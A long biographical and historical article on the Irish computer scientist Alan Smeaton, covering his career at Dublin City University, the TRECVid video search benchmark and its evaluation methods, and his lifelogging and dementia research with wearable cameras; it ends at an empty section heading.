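# Alan Smeaton: Career, Research and Views on Artificial Intelligence

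## Career at Dublin City University and the founding of Insight

Alan F. Smeaton is an Irish computer scientist who has made his career at Dublin City University (DCU). He joined as a lecturer in 1987, became a full professor ten years later, and from 2013 to 2017 directed DCU's part of the Insight Centre for Data Analytics, a publicly funded research centre with sites at several Irish universities. He was also the founding coordinator of TRECVid, a yearly test in which research groups run their video search systems on the same material. In January 2024 the Irish government appointed him to its AI Advisory Council, a group of unpaid experts on AI policy.

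Smeaton's field is information retrieval, the study of how to find the items in a large collection that answer a person's query. In *Alan Smeaton MRIA*, an essay for Ireland's national academy, Smeaton (2021) described the task he started with as using statistical models to match a typed query against a collection of documents. A retrieval program estimates how useful each document is likely to be, rather than looking up one right answer. It typically bases the estimate on how often the query's words occur in the document and how rare they are elsewhere, and then ranks the documents. Web search engines are a familiar example. The estimates can be wrong, so researchers need to measure how wrong they are, and Smeaton has spent a good part of his career organising such measurements.

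### From physics to computing

Smeaton took all three of his degrees at University College Dublin (UCD). His January 2020 CV lists a BSc (1976 to 1980), an MSc by research (1980 to 1982) and a PhD in computer science (1983 to 1987) (Smeaton, 2020). He had gone to UCD for physics. In *Alan Smeaton and the wonders of data analytics*, he told the student journalist Orla O Driscoll that computer science was a new subject there and that he liked it more. The class was small enough for UCD to teach it in Portacabins behind what is now the main library.

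Smeaton became a lecturer at the National Institute for Higher Education in Dublin in the year he finished his doctorate. The institute became DCU two years later. He was promoted to senior lecturer in 1992, was a visiting researcher in Grenoble in 1995, and became a full professor in 1997. By his own account, he was then the youngest full professor of computing in Ireland. He ran the School of Computing from 1999 to 2002 and again for a few months from September 2019.

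He was also dean of the faculty to which the school belonged, from at least 2000 to 2002, though sources disagree on the full term. Smeaton's CV gives 2000 to 2002 in one line and 1999 to 2002 in another. An older speaker biography for his Microsoft talk, *Memex Summit (Digital Memories Workshop)*, gives 1998 to 2004. That biography is more credible for having been written within a few years of the events, since it describes him as still running a centre whose directorship he gave up in 2008.

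### From text to video

His early research applied natural language processing, the computer analysis of ordinary written language, to searching text. Around 1990 he was working on hypertext, looking for ways to use the pattern of links between documents to speed up searches. The World Wide Web then arrived, followed within a few years by AltaVista, Lycos, Excite, Google and other search engines. In his 2021 essay, Smeaton recalls that this split his field, with publicly funded researchers struggling to make progress because they had a small fraction of the data and computers available to researchers at the search companies. He gives this as his reason for moving to images and then to video.

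Smeaton wrote this recollection some twenty years later, but the timing fits. In 1999 he founded the Centre for Digital Video Processing at DCU, which he directed until 2008 and which at one point had 45 full-time researchers. In the same essay, written in February 2021, he argues that the gap has since narrowed and that most real innovation in his area now comes from publicly funded groups. That was before companies' large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text) changed the comparison.

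Two larger collaborations followed. From 2003 to 2007 he was a principal investigator, a researcher who leads all or part of a funded project, in the Adaptive Information Cluster. These dates come from DeepAI's *Alan F. Smeaton*, a profile on an aggregator site and not a strong source. He was also deputy director of CLARITY, the Centre for Sensor Web Technologies, which is much better documented. CLARITY studied sensor networks and how to use their readings. According to DCU Water Institute's *Principal Investigators*, it had more than 120 researchers at several sites and had secured over €35 million in competitive funding. Smeaton dates his post there from 2007 to 2012 in his CV and from 2008 to 2013 on his homepage. His work with wearable cameras and other sensors in these years led him into lifelogging, the continuous automatic recording of a person's daily life.

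At CLARITY he helped to run a research centre spread over several sites, which he had not done at the video centre. Insight would be the same kind of organisation, but several times larger.

### Insight

Insight began in 2013 with funding from companies and from Science Foundation Ireland, then the state agency for scientific research. The agency has since merged with the Irish Research Council to form Research Ireland (The Irish Times, *Impact of AI on Ireland's energy demands*, 2025). The centre's subject was data analytics, which means drawing useful conclusions from large volumes of data, largely by machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples.

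Some idea of its size comes from The Irish Times' *The professor who helps people find things*, an interview with Smeaton from about three years later. Insight then involved 400 researchers and 52 companies. The State and industry together had put up a five-year budget of €85 million, which made it the largest of Science Foundation Ireland's research centres by money invested. In his CV, however, Smeaton has €88 million over six years, and calls it the largest non-capital research award that any government in Ireland had ever made. ("Non-capital" means that the money goes on people and running costs, and not on buildings.)

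The two figures cannot cover exactly the same funding. The newspaper's €85 million includes companies' money, so it should be larger than Smeaton's figure for the government's share, but it is smaller. Smeaton's figure may be larger because it covers an extra year, or because he included the companies' contributions. Spread evenly, the newspaper's figure is €17 million a year and his is a little under €15 million. The €85 million is slightly better supported because a national newspaper published it and said who paid, but the reporter was interviewing Smeaton and may have got the number from him.

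Smeaton shared in setting up Insight with its other founding directors, and he directed the part of it at DCU, not the whole centre. On his homepage he calls himself "Co-Founding Director", and in a statement for the Irish Research Council, *Professor Alan Smeaton reflects on his work with the Irish Research Council* (2018), he described himself as one of the founding directors. The government and DCU use much the same wording. In October 2016 his team at DCU had about 85 people, roughly a fifth of Insight's 400 researchers, according to *Leaders’ Insights* (2016), an interview republished by DCU Invent, the university's commercialisation office.

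Smeaton may have contributed more to winning Insight's funding than to running the centre. In his CV, he calls himself "Submission Lead" for Insight, which would mean he led the joint application on behalf of all the universities. His homepage doesn't mention this role, and the CV is the only evidence for it.

As director he kept teaching, including first-year undergraduates and master's students. In the DCU Invent interview he mostly described holding several roles at once, but he also criticised his field. He thought its biggest challenge was hype and fear, because people expected data science both to improve the world and to take their jobs, and somebody had to temper both expectations. He also disliked the habit of simply redeploying a technique that had worked in one field, such as education, in another, such as farming. He called this "kind of lazy" and attributed it to a shortage of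 trained people. Insight faced the same temptation. He told The Irish Times that its range of applications set it apart but was also its main difficulty, since the centre could be "pulled in every direction".

One of those directions was automatic captioning, in which a program generates a sentence describing a picture. The systems he described to the newspaper could identify a traffic cone with about 60 per cent accuracy, a road with 75 per cent and a truck with 80. He was struck by how quickly they had reached even these modest figures. Progress had been slow until researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In 2016 he reckoned that the field had advanced further in three years than in the previous thirty.

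Smeaton stepped down as director at the end of 2017. He announced his departure in the statement for the Irish Research Council, posted weeks later on 17 January 2018, and his homepage also gives 2017. His CV lists his term as 2013 to 2018, but he also writes there that he oversaw the DCU team "until 2017". The 2018 date probably comes from rounding up a departure at the turn of the year. MDWiki's *Alan Smeaton*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, gives an unsupported date of 2019.

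He said in the statement that he had been director for "about a decade", which can only be right if he was counting his years at CLARITY. He left because he wanted more time for research that interested him directly, which by then was research on human memory. He wrote that he had spent years building systems to help people find information, and that half the time they were looking for something they had once known and forgotten, but he had never asked why they forgot.

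### Honours and service

Smeaton's honours have mostly been for his work on indexing and retrieving images, sound and video. Indexing means labelling material in advance so that a search can find it. DCU gave him its President's Research Award in 2002 for his contribution to research in science and engineering, and another award in 2009 for his work on digital video processing. His first major award from outside the university was the 2011 Tony Kent Strix Award, which the UK eInformation Group gave him for "sustained contributions" to the indexing and retrieval of image, audio and video data.

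In May 2013, the year Insight began, the Royal Irish Academy elected Smeaton a member for what DCU's *Professor Alan Smeaton admitted to RIA* (2013) called his "world-class contribution to science". Membership is the highest academic honour in Ireland. The Academy later gave him its Gold Medal for Engineering Sciences, which recognises a lifetime of scholarship. It awards only two medals a year, and the other went to the economist Philip Lane, then governor of the Central Bank. Smeaton received the 2015 medal in February 2016, and the Academy's profile page, *Alan Francis Smeaton*, gives both years.

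In 2017 he became a Fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) "for contributions to multimedia information indexing and retrieval". Fellow is the IEEE's highest grade of membership, and according to the Academy he was the fourteenth person in Ireland to reach it. He also shared the Niwa-Takayanagi Prize, awarded by a Japanese institute of television engineers for achievements in video media and for promoting basic research, and the 2018 Mark Everingham Prize, awarded for service to other researchers in computer vision.

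Smeaton received his most specialised honour in 2022 from SIGMM, the multimedia group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists. SIGMM gave him its award for outstanding technical contributions to multimedia computing, communications and applications. He had chaired the group from 2017 to 2021. He notes in his CV that, while chair, he stayed out of organising and reviewing for the conferences it sponsored.

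He held public posts in research funding over the same years. The government appointed him to the board of the Irish Research Council for two terms, from 2012 to 2018, after a year on the body that preceded it. The council was then funding almost 1,400 researchers at a time. From 2015 to 2018 he also sat on the scientific committee of COST, a European programme with a budget of over €300 million that funds networks of researchers.

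In January 2020 Smeaton claimed more than 700 refereed publications and an h-index of 66, meaning that 66 of his papers had each been cited at least 66 times. The online computer science index csauthors lists at least 495 papers from 1981 to 2025 on its page *Alan F. Smeaton*. Such an index will miss work in other fields and in smaller venues, and Smeaton has collaborated widely outside computing, so the two numbers do not necessarily conflict, though the lower one is the safer minimum. By the end of 2016 he had also supervised 50 research students to graduation, most of them at doctoral level.

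### Present status

Smeaton has probably retired from his chair. The news site Gript described him as Emeritus Professor of Computing at DCU when he appeared before the Irish parliament's new committee on AI on 10 June 2025. However, the Insight Centre lists him on its staff page, *Prof. Alan Smeaton*, as a full professor since 1997 and a principal investigator.

The two can hardly both be current. Under DCU's *Emeritus Policy*, in force since March 2024, "emeritus" is an honorary title for retired professors, and the university must complete the award by the date of retirement. The title normally lasts three years and can be renewed. The holder is no longer an employee, has no right to an office or laboratory, and may not be lead principal investigator on a grant, though a dean can approve a shared role.

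The staff page is almost certainly the source that is out of date. It lists 18,052 citations for Smeaton, compared with 16,931 in his CV of January 2020. He was gaining about 1,100 citations a year at that time, so the page probably dates from around the start of 2021 and is not evidence about 2025.

His retirement date is less certain. HEAnet's *Professor Alan Smeaton*, a 2024 speaker biography from the company that runs Ireland's academic computer network, still lists him as Professor of Computing. So does the Government of Ireland's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*, which reflects changes made in November 2024. If both used his current title, he retired between then and June 2025. The evidence for the emeritus title is Gript's report. The Insight Centre's *Insight members address Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI* (2025), published nine days after the hearing, calls him only "Professor"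 and an Insight member, which is consistent with either status.

Whether or not he has retired, Smeaton has continued to work. The csauthors index lists a paper of his from May 2025 and another from September 2025, the later one on analysing the barks that assistance dogs use to signal a seizure. In 2026 he was on the four-member advisory board of ACM Multimedia, the main international conference in his field, with DCU as his affiliation. The conference gives no starting date for the appointment, so it may not be new.

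## TRECVid: comparing video search systems on shared tests

In the 1980s Smeaton tried to improve text search by analysing grammar. A program that only counts words cannot tell "Venetian blind" from "blind Venetian", but one that analyses the phrase might. He presented work on this in Pisa in 1986. Two years later he and C. J. van Rijsbergen, a pioneer of information retrieval, reported an experiment in parsing users' queries. He was still working on phrases in the late 1990s, according to an online index of retrieval papers.

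Smeaton needed a good test to find out whether grammar helped, but there were few in the 1980s. *The Scholarly Impact of TRECVid (2003-2009)* (Thornley, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), which Smeaton co-wrote, describes the public test collections of the time as small, narrow and over-used. NIST set up TREC to provide better ones. Smeaton's CV lists him as a member of its founding steering group from 1991 to 1996, and he and David Lewis gave a paper on language processing at the first conference, in November 1992.

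TREC builds on experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, as Sauter, Gasser and colleagues recount in *Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval* (2024). The organisers fix a set of documents and queries, and people judge which documents answer each query. Research groups can then compare different programs on the same problem. In his CV Smeaton calls TREC "the single most significant factor" in improving the quality of search. This is a founder's view, and it fits poorly with his account of the 1990s, in which the web search companies had most of the data and computing power.

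That imbalance had led Smeaton to video, and TRECVid eased part of the problem because NIST obtained the footage and gave every team the same material. In his essay for the Royal Irish Academy, Smeaton credits recent progress in image and video analysis to cheaper computing, better machine learning, and more open data, which he says includes benchmarks.

### How a TRECVid year works

TREC added a video track in 2001. Twelve groups took part that year and 19 the next. The track became a separate evaluation, TRECVid, in 2003. Its yearly routine has changed little. NIST's *Schedule* for 2025 put the call for participants in February, the release of the search queries in April and the deadline for results in late July.

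The 2019 search task is a good example of the steps, which Awad, Butt and colleagues describe in *TRECVID 2019* (2020). NIST first released about 1,000 hours of video from the sharing site Vimeo, already divided into 1,082,657 shots. A shot is what the camera records between one cut and the next. NIST also issued 30 written queries, including "person in front of a curtain indoors" and "one or more picnic tables outdoors".

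For each query, a team's system returned a list of up to 1,000 shots, ranked from most to least likely to match. The lists for all the queries together make up a "run". Teams may submit several runs, usually to compare different settings of one system. In 2019, ten teams submitted 47 runs for the main test.

Judging a million shots for each of 30 queries was impractical, so NIST used pooling. It merged the runs' ranked lists, removed duplicates and had assessors judge only shots from this pool. They judged every shot that any run had placed in its top 250, plus a random 11.1 per cent of the remaining shots from ranks 251 to 1,000. Ten assessors shared the work, with one assigned to each query. They watched each shot with the sound on and marked whether it matched the query. They then rechecked shots that at least ten runs had ranked in their top 200. In total, they judged 181,649 shots and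 found 23,549 that matched.

NIST then scored every run with the same software and the same judgments. Its usual measure is average precision. Suppose that a system returns five clips, and that those at ranks 1, 3 and 5 are relevant. Precision is the share of clips so far that are relevant, so it is 1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/5 at rank 5. Average precision is the sum of these three numbers divided by the number of relevant clips in the whole collection:

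- If only three relevant clips exist, the score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.76.
- If a fourth exists and the system missed it, the score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4 = 0.57.

The score also depends on the order of the results. If the only three relevant clips had come at ranks 3, 4 and 5, the score would have been 0.48. A run's overall score is the mean of its scores on all the queries.

Calculating average precision requires dividing by the total number of relevant clips, which nobody knows for a collection of a million shots. TRECVid therefore uses "inferred" average precision, a statistical estimate from the sampled judgments. Roughly, each relevant clip found in a one-in-nine sample counts as nine.

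### From finding cuts to describing scenes

The 2003 tasks were mostly about breaking video into usable pieces. Systems had to find the boundaries between shots, divide television news into stories, and detect general features of a shot, such as what kind of scene it showed. Search was also a task from the start, but systems could partly rely on searching a transcript of the speech. That became harder in 2005 and 2006, when the collection included Chinese and Arabic news. Automatic speech recognition followed by machine translation produced transcripts so poor that teams had to rely more on the pictures.

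The organisers dropped shot boundary detection after 2007, when progress seemed to have levelled off. They had also begun to move beyond news, adding Dutch television magazine programmes and unedited BBC footage in 2007 and airport security video in 2008. They introduced new tasks with this material, including summarising the BBC footage, spotting events in the airport video and finding near-duplicate videos.

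From 2010 to 2015 one task was to detect single concepts, such as an aeroplane or a bridge. Another was to find a particular person, object or place from example pictures, and from 2013 systems did this by searching 464 hours of the BBC soap opera *EastEnders*. The organisers made this second task harder in stages. By 2019 a system had to find a named character doing a specified action, and shouting was the easiest action to find.

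Search by written description returned as a separate task in 2016. Captioning, in which a system writes a sentence about a short video, began around the same time. The pooling method does not suit captioning, because two good captions can share few words. NIST evaluated the 2019 captions with both automatic measures borrowed from machine translation and ratings by online workers. *TRECVID 2020* (Awad, Butt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2020 programme also included tasks on disaster footage and on summarising the main events in the lives of three *EastEnders* characters.

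The winning methods changed along with the tasks. Many earlier search systems used "concept banks", large sets of separate detectors, and matched the detectors' outputs to the words of the query. By 2019 the leading systems instead placed text and video in a shared mathematical space, where a description lies close to the shots that fit it. Queries that combined a person, an action and a place were still much harder than queries for something simply visible, such as a painted face.

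### Who did what

Smeaton calls himself "joint (and founding) coordinator" of TRECVid from 2001 to 2018, and he shared the work with researchers at other institutions. He wrote the report on the first video track with Paul Over of NIST and R. Taban, and the report on the second with Over alone. *TREC 2006 Video Retrieval Evaluation Introductions* (Over, Kraaij and colleagues, 2006) lists that year's organisers as Over, Tzveta Ianeva and Lori Buckland at NIST, Wessel Kraaij at the Dutch research organisation TNO, and Smeaton at DCU.

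The slides from that year's workshop give some idea of how they divided the work. Smeaton and Ianeva (2006), in *TRECVID-2006*, presented the search task, and Kraaij and Over (2006), in *TRECVID-2006 High-Level Feature task*, presented feature detection. NIST staff watched the videos and wrote the search queries. NIST distributed the data, employed the assessors and, with other US government agencies, paid for the evaluation.

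The overview paper *TRECVID 2009* lists Over as first author, and the 2019 and 2020 overviews list George Awad of NIST first. Smeaton was eleventh of fourteen authors in 2019, a year after he stepped down as coordinator, according to his CV. By then other people were running individual tasks. For example, Georges Quénot's laboratory in Grenoble worked with NIST to coordinate the task of searching for video by written description.

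In 2006 a participating group at the University of Amsterdam gave the other teams the output of its 101 feature detectors. DCU also took part, and Smeaton co-authored its entries in 2001 and 2002, so he was helping to run a test that his own group was taking. NIST's staff wrote the queries and judged the results, which was a reasonable safeguard.

### The 2011 study of TRECVid's impact

Clare Thornley and Andrea Johnson of University College Dublin, with Smeaton and Hyowon Lee of DCU, tried to measure how much research TRECVid had made possible. They counted the publications from 2003 to 2009 that "could not have been written" without its data or testing, and the citations to those publications.

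They chose Google Scholar because it covers computer science conferences far better than its rivals, and searched it one year at a time for the word "TRECVid". For 2008, their pilot search found 586 documents there and 130 in Scopus, a commercial database. An expert in video retrieval then removed duplicates and papers that only mentioned TRECVid in passing, which left 2,073 publications with 15,828 citations. Of these publications, 310 were unrefereed papers for TRECVid's own workshop.

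Thornley and colleagues report an average of 9.58 citations per paper, but this is the mean of the seven yearly averages. Dividing total citations by total papers gives 7.6. Neither figure is a good guide to a typical paper, since a few papers received a large share of the citations. One of them, which the organisers recommended citing in any mention of TRECVid, had more than 400.

They also examined whether teams that did well in the tests later received more citations. They picked three high-scoring and three low-scoring teams from 2006 and counted citations to the papers those teams published the next year.

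| Teams | Papers in 2007 | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three high-scoring | 55 | 990 | 18.0 |
| Three low-scoring | 8 | 48 | 6.0 |
| All TRECVid papers | 382 | 3,562 | 9.3 |

This is weak evidence for the strong connection the study reports, because the low-scoring teams had only eight papers between them. One more paper with 50 citations would have raised their average from 6.0 to 10.9. The high-scoring teams may also have been larger or better known, which could explain both their scores and their citations.

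The final comparison covered five researchers at different career stages, whom experts had chosen as representative. Four of them had more citations per paper for their TRECVid work than for their other work.

The study is good evidence that many people used TRECVid and published from it. It can't show how much of that research would have happened anyway, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The team put its data online, so others can check the counts. But the favourable interpretation of them is partly Smeaton's, and he had helped to found TRECVid and was still helping to run it at the time.

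### What the scores can and cannot show

TRECVid results show how several systems compare on the same queries and the same video, but they do not always show which system is best. In 2019, for example, the top five automatic search runs did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

Pooling adds further uncertainty because it misses relevant clips. The 2019 assessors found 4,211 relevant clips in their 11.1 per cent sample of the lower ranks. If that sample was typical, about 34,000 others were among the clips nobody watched, more than the assessors found in total. Scores that ignored this would overstate every system's performance and be unfair to any later system that found the missing clips.

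The organisers argue in their defence that the ranking of systems can be sound even when the count of relevant items is not. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, cite a test by the computer scientist Justin Zobel on TREC's text collections. Zobel took each run in turn, removed from the answer key the relevant documents that only this run had found, and scored it again. This simulates scoring a new system whose results were never in the pool. In the 1996 collection, runs had gained only 0.5 per cent on average from their unique finds, and 3.5 per cent at most.

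Incomplete answer keys may be a bigger problem for video. Awad's *TREC 2025 Ad-hoc Video Search (AVS) Track Overview* reports that about 36 per cent of the relevant shots in the 2025 search task's pool came from one system alone. That year's teams searched for the same 20 things as in 2024, and the assessors added more than 109,000 judgments to the earlier ones. Most runs scored higher with the enlarged answer key than with the 2024 key alone, which suggests that the older key had undervalued them.

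NIST has responded by judging more shots. In 2025 it judged every shot down to rank 300 and a quarter of those below that, and it sent back for review any neighbouring shots that looked alike but had received different verdicts. Smeaton had worked on this problem himself in a 2001 paper with Sabrina Keenan and Gary Keogh on how pool depth affects TREC's results.

Teams can also tune their systems to the test, so that a high score reflects familiarity with one collection more than general ability. The organisers guard against this mainly by writing new queries and by replacing the collection every few years. Teams in the search task also have no complete answer key to train on, because assessors judge the shots only after teams submit them. NIST also tries to reduce the temptation. Its *TREC Video Retrieval Evaluation* page prohibits advertising based on the results and warns that some teams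 deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another.

Frequent changes make it harder to measure progress. A score of 0.3 on television news is not equivalent to 0.3 on Vimeo clips, and Awad and colleagues said they could not compare the 2019 search results with those of earlier years. To address this, they added a second set of 20 queries that stayed the same from 2019 to 2021. Teams submitted results for these each year, and NIST held back the 2019 results to judge them alongside those from 2020.

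The queries repeated in 2025 served a similar purpose. Scored against the 2024 answer key, 12 of the 2025 runs beat the best 2024 run. This is probably real progress, especially as the older key tended to undervalue the newer systems, but teams that entered in 2024 had already seen the queries, so tuning may account for some of the gain. Repeating queries makes results comparable across years but also makes the test easier to prepare for.

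Sauter and colleagues argue that tests like these, in which a system submits its results in one batch, also fail to capture a person's experience of using it. TRECVid did run interactive searches for years, and Sauter and colleagues trace later live video search contests back to them. But in 2019 nobody entered the version of the main search task in which a person could give the system feedback on its first results.

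In *Evaluation Campaigns and TRECvid* (2006), Smeaton, Over and Kraaij set out arguments for and against evaluation campaigns and concluded that the campaigns had had "a very positive impact on research progress". All three were running TRECVid at the time. The evidence supports their narrower point that shared tests let small groups compare methods they could not otherwise have compared.

### TRECVid in 2025 and 2026

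NIST has made TRECVid part of TREC again (*Call for Participation*, 2026), though it still uses the TRECVid name on its web pages. TREC 2025 had ten tracks, two of them on video.

One task was search by written description, in which eight teams submitted 29 runs on about 1,300 hours of Vimeo clips. The median score was 0.317. Most systems now used a fast model to pick out likely shots, then a large model that handles both images and text to check them.

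The other track, which was new, had systems answer questions about YouTube clips of around 30 seconds, either in their own words or by ranking four possible answers. *Video Question Answering (VQA) 2025 Track* (Awad, Purushotham and Godil, 2025) reports that the top three systems reached about 75 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25. Questions about timing were the easiest, while those about counting and common sense were harder. Most of the multiple-choice entries used small open models from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't measure what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026.

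Only video question answering continued in 2026. The call for TREC 2026 lists seven tracks but no video search, which had been part of TRECVid since it began. NIST's *Video Question Answering (VQA)* page describes plans to test systems on both short and long videos, using about 1,457 short YouTube clips that people had annotated in 2025, longer film scenes and some new YouTube clips.

The change also affects the judging. People still write most of the questions and correct answers, but software compares each system's answer with the correct one, without a pool of results or an assessor to watch them. Another new track, AutoJudge, tests whether large language models can take over more of the assessors' work, and ranks them by how closely they agree with human judgments.

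## Recording and studying people: lifelogging, memory and student data

TRECVid tested programs on footage that other people had shot. Over the same years, Smeaton's group at DCU also collected its own pictures by having people wear a camera all day. They wore the SenseCam, which Microsoft Research in Cambridge developed mainly as a memory aid. It hangs from the neck on a cord and has a wide-angle lens but no viewfinder. Sensors for light, temperature, movement and body heat trigger it about every 22 seconds on average.

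In *Managing a Life of Lifelogged SenseCam Images*, a talk from his years at CLARITY, Smeaton listed a team of 14 including himself and thanked Microsoft Research for the cameras. A busy day could produce 5,000 pictures, too many to look through. The group therefore had to find the few useful images among many dull ones, a problem close to one Smeaton already knew from video.

### From a day's pictures to a searchable record

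The first step was to split each day into events, such as a journey to work or a meal. Doherty, Pauly-Takacs and colleagues (2012), in *Experiences of Aiding Autobiographical Memory Using the SenseCam*, chose events because psychologists think that people also remember their lives in this way. Their program finds the boundaries from the sensor readings alone, which is much faster than analysing the pictures:

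1. It compares neighbouring two-minute blocks of readings. Shorter blocks would start a new event whenever the wearer glanced away from a friend.
2. It puts the readings from the different sensors on one scale and keeps the lowest score at each point, so it proposes a boundary only when every sensor shows a change.
3. It accepts the proposals that score well above the average.
4. It removes boundaries that fall within three minutes of each other.

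Five people wore the camera for a month to test this, and marked the true boundaries by hand for 61 usable days. The program did 29 per cent better than earlier methods on the F1 measure, which combines the share of proposed boundaries that are right with the share of real ones found. The best version scored about 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The article's counts don't agree, because it reports 2,986 boundaries in 61 days, or about 49 a day, but an average of 19 events a day. A user who lands near the right event can usually find the picture, so mistakes do limited harm.

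Each event then needs a key image to represent it on screen. *A Survey on Recent Advances of Computer Vision Algorithms for Egocentric Video* (2015) describes an early SenseCam study that compared ways of choosing one. Events with a lot of movement, such as walking home, were the hardest, because their pictures can look nothing alike. To compare events with each other, the DCU group measured the colours and edges in several pictures from each. An average event had about 100 pictures, and using the middle 35 gave at least 90 per cent of the accuracy of using them all.

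The group's browser let users search by who, what, when and where. It estimated the number of people from the faces in the pictures, and it could label some activities, such as eating or working at a computer. It also scored each event's importance, based on faces and on how different the event looked from others at about the same time on the same day of the week. A restaurant dinner on a Thursday would stand out from the usual Thursday dinners at home.

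Retrieval worked well only for routine events. When users searched for events similar to a common one, such as driving, 69 per cent of the top five results were relevant. For 23 more specific requests, in a larger collection of 22,125 events, the figure was 30 per cent. Doherty and colleagues thought this was partly because unusual events have few matches, and partly because comparing colours does not reveal what an event means.

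### Searching two and a half years of one life

The group's most ambitious memory study had a single participant, Cathal Gurrin, a DCU lecturer and one of the article's authors. He had worn a SenseCam for two and a half years and collected 2,579,455 pictures, which the program divided into 29,301 events.

Gurrin first listed 50 memories from the period as they came to mind, which took about half an hour. He rated them for novelty and personal importance, and did the same for the 50 events the program ranked most important and for 50 random ones. His own memories scored highest, followed by the program's choices and then the random events, with significant differences between all three. So faces and novelty are some guide to what mattered to him, though a poorer one than his memory.

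About six months later, Gurrin tried to find his 50 memories in the collection. He started with the group's older browser. Doherty, Moulin and Smeaton had designed it around the characteristics of human memory (*Automatically assisting human memory*), and it allowed searches only by date and visual similarity. Gurrin searched for 12 events with it, taking a median of 774 seconds each, before the team gave up on it. He looked for the other 38 with the new browser, and his median time fell to 127 seconds.

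The comparison is rough because he searched for different events with each browser, had already had some practice when he switched, and knew the system far better than an ordinary user would. Those differences probably don't explain a sixfold gap, but they make its true size uncertain. The team considered two minutes too slow for users who expect prompt answers.

### SenseCam pictures and dementia

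Smeaton also worked with Paulina Piasek and Kate Irving of DCU's nursing school on a harder case than Gurrin's, using the camera with people who had dementia. Reminiscence therapy usually draws on the distant past, which people with dementia tend to remember best. The DCU team used pictures from the previous few days instead, hoping that talking about them would help people keep a sense of who they were.

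Each participant wore the camera for seven weeks and had 14 sessions of 45 minutes with a therapist. The sessions followed the rules of Cognitive Stimulation Therapy, an established treatment in which the therapist asks people for their opinions and avoids testing them on facts.

*Case Study in SenseCam use as an Intervention Technology for Early-Stage Dementia* (Piasek, Irving and Smeaton, 2012) describes the first participant, an 87-year-old man referred to as John. He usually did not recognise the SenseCam pictures as his own, and told the therapist, "That's a great collection you have there." The team added a caption to every picture to remind him that he had worn the camera. Another difficulty was that he turned to his wife for answers and she tended to quiz him on names and places.

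One session went much better. John looked at pictures of a men's group he attended. He gave the group's name, which he could not remember at the previous session, recognised many of the members, and described parts of the room that the pictures did not show. The therapist noted that he may have been remembering the meetings in general rather than that particular day. It is also unclear how much the pictures helped, because his wife was out of the room and the therapist had been building up John's confidence.

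*Using Lifelogging to Help Construct the Identity of People with Dementia* (Piasek, Irving and Smeaton, 2014) added two more participants. The pictures gave the therapist a fuller idea of how all three now lived. John, for instance, spoke of himself as a traveller and sportsman, but his pictures showed outings within his own city and sport on television. The participants were less enthusiastic about the pictures. Dolores, also 87, said her own photograph collection represented her better, because the SenseCam showed only what she did now.

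Tests of cognition, mood, communication and quality of life found no significant change. This is weak evidence either way, because standard tests of this kind cannot reach significance with three people, however much they improve. The study also had no comparison group, so even a clear improvement might have come from 14 friendly visits rather than the therapy. Piasek and colleagues asked for a randomised trial before anyone recommended the therapy. For now, there is better evidence that it benefits carers and professionals, who may learn something about the person they are looking after.

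### Privacy and the people in the pictures

In the dementia studies, both the participant and the carer signed a consent form, and the therapist checked before every session that the participant was still willing. Participants chose when to wear the camera and could stop it with a privacy button. The researchers deleted the pictures at the end, except any that participants chose to donate.

The camera still caught things people had not meant to share. It recorded one man's pipe-smoking, which he had not mentioned, and John's wine, which made his wife self-conscious. John's consent was especially awkward because he kept forgetting he was wearing a camera. The therapist explained the research again each time, and John was happy to continue.

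Bystanders have much less control, as they may not know the camera is there. In *An Ethical Framework for Automated, Wearable Cameras in Health Behavior Research*, Kelly, Marshall and colleagues warned that people who meet a wearer may feel uncomfortable or find that their privacy has suffered. Aiden Doherty, who had led much of the DCU work, co-wrote that paper, but Smeaton did not. Smeaton did co-write an article with Doherty, Kelly and colleagues (2013) that listed ethics and privacy among the obstacles to wider use of the cameras.

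The group's methods made this problem harder to avoid, because its measure of importance gave more weight to events with faces in them. The pictures it ranked highest were therefore often of other people. Doherty and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that concern about showing people who had not consented was one reason lifelogging had no shared test collection like TRECVid's. They also raised questions about who owns a lifelog after its owner dies and whether a court could demand one as evidence.

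### Lifelog search since then

*The State-of-the-Art in Lifelog Retrieval* (Tran, Bailer and colleagues, 2025) describes the shared collection used in the Lifelog Search Challenge, a live contest held every year since 2018. The collection contains 725,000 pictures taken over 18 months, along with heart rate, location and other readings. The organisers blurred or removed identifiable faces and personal documents, and DCU's ethics board reviewed the process. Blurring protects bystanders without asking them, but it also removes much of the information about who was there.

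In the contest's oldest task, teams have five minutes to find a particular moment that matches a description. The organisers add a detail every 30 seconds, to imitate someone gradually remembering more. A correct answer earns 100 points, minus up to 50 for time and 10 for each wrong attempt. A team that succeeds after two and a half minutes and one mistake gets 100 − 25 − 10 = 65. In newer tasks, teams find every picture that fits a description or answer a question, such as how often the wearer visited an outdoor market in a given month.

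Most systems have moved from labels to the method that also became dominant in TRECVid, which represents pictures and text in one mathematical space. Many now add a large language model so that users can search by conversation. The 2025 review covers only expert users, who typically helped to build the systems they operate, because novices' results varied too much to compare. It therefore shows what the technology can do but gives little indication of how well an ordinary person would manage with it. The experts are, however, at a disadvantage because they are searching someone else's lifelog.

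In *Lifelogging As An Extreme Form of Personal Information Management* (2024), Tran, Gurrin and Smeaton drew lessons from the contest. They complained mainly that companies make more use of people's data than the people themselves do. Someone who wants their own records usually has to download a separate file from each service or device and analyse it unaided. The contest showed that searching across such records was possible, but its systems were specialist tools. Existing consumer products mostly stored data and left the analysis to the user.

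They expected large language models to fill the gap by retrieving a person's records and answering questions from them. They describe this as fine-tuning, or further training, but the technique they name normally leaves the model unchanged and gives it the relevant records to read. They pointed to Google, which in September 2023 had connected its Bard chatbot to users' emails and documents. They thought the big internet companies would probably provide such services, and that this would raise new questions about privacy. The companies that already held most of the data would then also control the tools for searching it.

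### What makes a video memorable

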